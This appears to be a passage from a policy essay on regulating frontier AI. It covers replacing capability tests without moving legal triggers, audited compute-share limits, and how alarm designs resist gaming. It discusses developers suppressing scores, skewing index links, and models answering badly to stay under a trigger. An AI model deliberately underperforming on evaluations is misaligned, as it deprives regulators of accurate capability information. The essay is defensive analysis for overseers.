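Relying on a panel's judgement also leaves more room for favouritism and incompetence, as Lifland and colleagues warned. A panel could reduce these problems by publishing its reasons, following its earlier decisions in similar cases and working to a deadline. Cotra makes a related argument that nobody can develop safety standards from evaluators' opaque judgements. Companies would gradually learn from published reasons what the panel counts as evidence, but a dishonest developer would also learn which evidence to manage.

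### Replacing tests without moving the trigger

An index needs new tests when models become too capable for the old ones or learn the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now succeed about half the time on new, harder tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It also warns that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. If an index kept its old tests, its scores would level off, and a developer could stay under the trigger without gaming anything.

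Issues in Science and Technology proposes that every major evaluation framework carry a sunset clause, so that a test lapses unless a review confirms that it still works. It also recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, to make it harder for any one interest to capture the process. A sunset clause needs a fallback, though, because developers would benefit from delaying a replacement test if the old one could lapse first. The law could keep the old trigger in force until the replacement is ready.

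Swapping tests can move the trigger by accident. Statistical offices face a similar problem when a product in a consumer price index disappears. Suppose a shop replaces a $50 radio with a better one that costs $60 that month and $66 the next. Comparing $66 with $50 would give a price rise of 32 percent. A statistician who has both radios' prices for the first month can link the two series and record only the 10 percent rise from $60 to $66.

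A regulator can do the same by giving both sets of tests to the same models.

| Model | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 |
| Q | 65 | 46 |
| R | 70 | 52 |

These scores fit the line new = 1.2 × old − 32, so a trigger of 65 on the old index corresponds to 46 on the new one. If officials left the number in the law at 65, a model would need the equivalent of about 81 on the old index to cross it. A change that looked like routine maintenance would then have raised the trigger by about 16 points on the old index.

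Developers would have a reason to skew the link between the old and new indices. If all three models scored 5 points too high on the new tests, the trigger would become 51, equivalent to about 69 on the old index. So a developer that normally wants low scores would want high ones on the new tests during the changeover, as car makers did when the EU planned to measure its new limits from a fresh baseline. The regulator can guard against this by linking the indices with older models that it keeps copies of and tests itself.

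Small errors also build up. If each replacement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, nine replacements produce a combined error with a standard deviation of three. Using the same reference models each time limits the drift, but very old models may score close to zero on new tests, which makes them useless for deciding where the line should be.

The Epoch AI index handles part of this automatically, because Ho and colleagues' method links a new benchmark to older ones through models tested on both. But adding data can change existing models' scores. A model just below the trigger in March could be just above it in June without being retested. A law would have to specify which version of the index counts, and whether a revision can create new duties for an old model.

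According to Issues in Science and Technology, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI medical devices calls for a plan, written in advance, of how a system will change and how those changes will be validated. An index's operator could write a similar plan for its tests. With each change, the operator would publish the trigger on both scales, the reference models' scores and the uncertainty in the link between the scales. This would take more staff and testing, and it would leave officials less freedom to move the trigger quietly.

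### Measuring computation instead

A regulator could avoid some of this upkeep by measuring the inputs to AI development instead of the outputs. A model can't lower the number of chip-hours a company has used by answering questions badly, and evaluators don't have to elicit its best performance. Dean and Larsen propose regular, audited disclosures of how each company divides its computing power, and a limit on the share used for capability research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already publishes such a breakdown for one company and describes plans for outside evaluators to monitor it.

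The proposal assumes that a company logs all its computing work, including who ran it and on what kind of chip. The company converts different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people sort the work into categories. Work counts as capability research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also improves safety. A third-party auditor then verifies the published totals. Each disclosure would also include an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that the company had not classified as capability research.

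Dean and Larsen estimate that, with further auditing measures added to this basic system, error could stay at around 6 percent even if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They base this figure on the system's design, since nobody has run such an audit on a company trying to defeat it. They also wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

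An error of 6 percent could be large or small depending on how a law counts it. For example, the law might set a limit of 15 percent of a company's computing power. If the error were 6 percentage points of the company's total, true use could reach 21 percent, 40 percent more than the law allowed. If it were 6 percent of the reported figure, true use would stay below 16 percent.

Definitions are another source of error. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how companies count computation create loopholes, and they propose accounting principles to reduce them. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect work arranged to avoid a compute rule. The hardest line to draw may be between safety research and capability research,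 since many projects serve both. Dean and Larsen's broad definition makes cheating harder, but it also counts some useful safety work against the limit.

Unlike a capability trigger, a fixed limit on the share of computing power applies whatever a model's score is, so companies have no reason to suppress the score. Lifland calls this kind of rule unconditional. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares it with rules on which models a company may use for AI research, such as requiring models that are several months old or below a set level of capability. A model's age is much easier to check than its capability, and a rule based on capability would again give companies a reason to suppress scores.

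But an unconditional limit also applies when the danger is low, and somebody has to give up the computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled whether computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. When the starting risk of catastrophe was 75 percent, taking it from customers early on cut the risk to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research came within a percentage point of that result. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including how quickly safety research produces benefits.

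Computation is also a poor guide to what a particular model can do, since training keeps getting more efficient, so it may be most useful as a check on scores. If audited records showed that a company had doubled its capability research in a year while its index score stayed flat and its competitors' scores rose by 10 points, regulators would have good reason to send in evaluators, even though the research might simply have failed.

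### How the three designs compare

The table compares the three kinds of alarm with none of these safeguards in place. The ratings are based on the reasoning and examples so far, because nobody has tested the designs side by side. "Shifting of effort" means moving work to abilities or stages of training that the measurements don't cover.

| Problem | Public composite | Composite with undisclosed weights | Divergence alarm |
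|---|---|---|---|
| Single-component gaming | Weak: developers can find the cheapest component | Better until developers work out the weights | Good for large changes if the tests are closely correlated |
| Coordinated gaming | Weak, though it can cost more than changing one component | Weak: lowering everything doesn't require the weights | Very weak: no gap opens |
| Shifting of effort | Weak: developers can see what the index leaves out | Weak unless the components are secret too | Some protection if a comparison measure covers the neglected work |
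| Leaks | Little to leak except test questions | Serious: a few published results can reveal fixed weights | Moderate: the method can be public, but the comparison questions can't |
| Fair notice | Good: developers can calculate where they stand | Poor before testing, better if the weights come out afterwards | Fair if an alarm leads only to an inspection, poor if it imposes duties |
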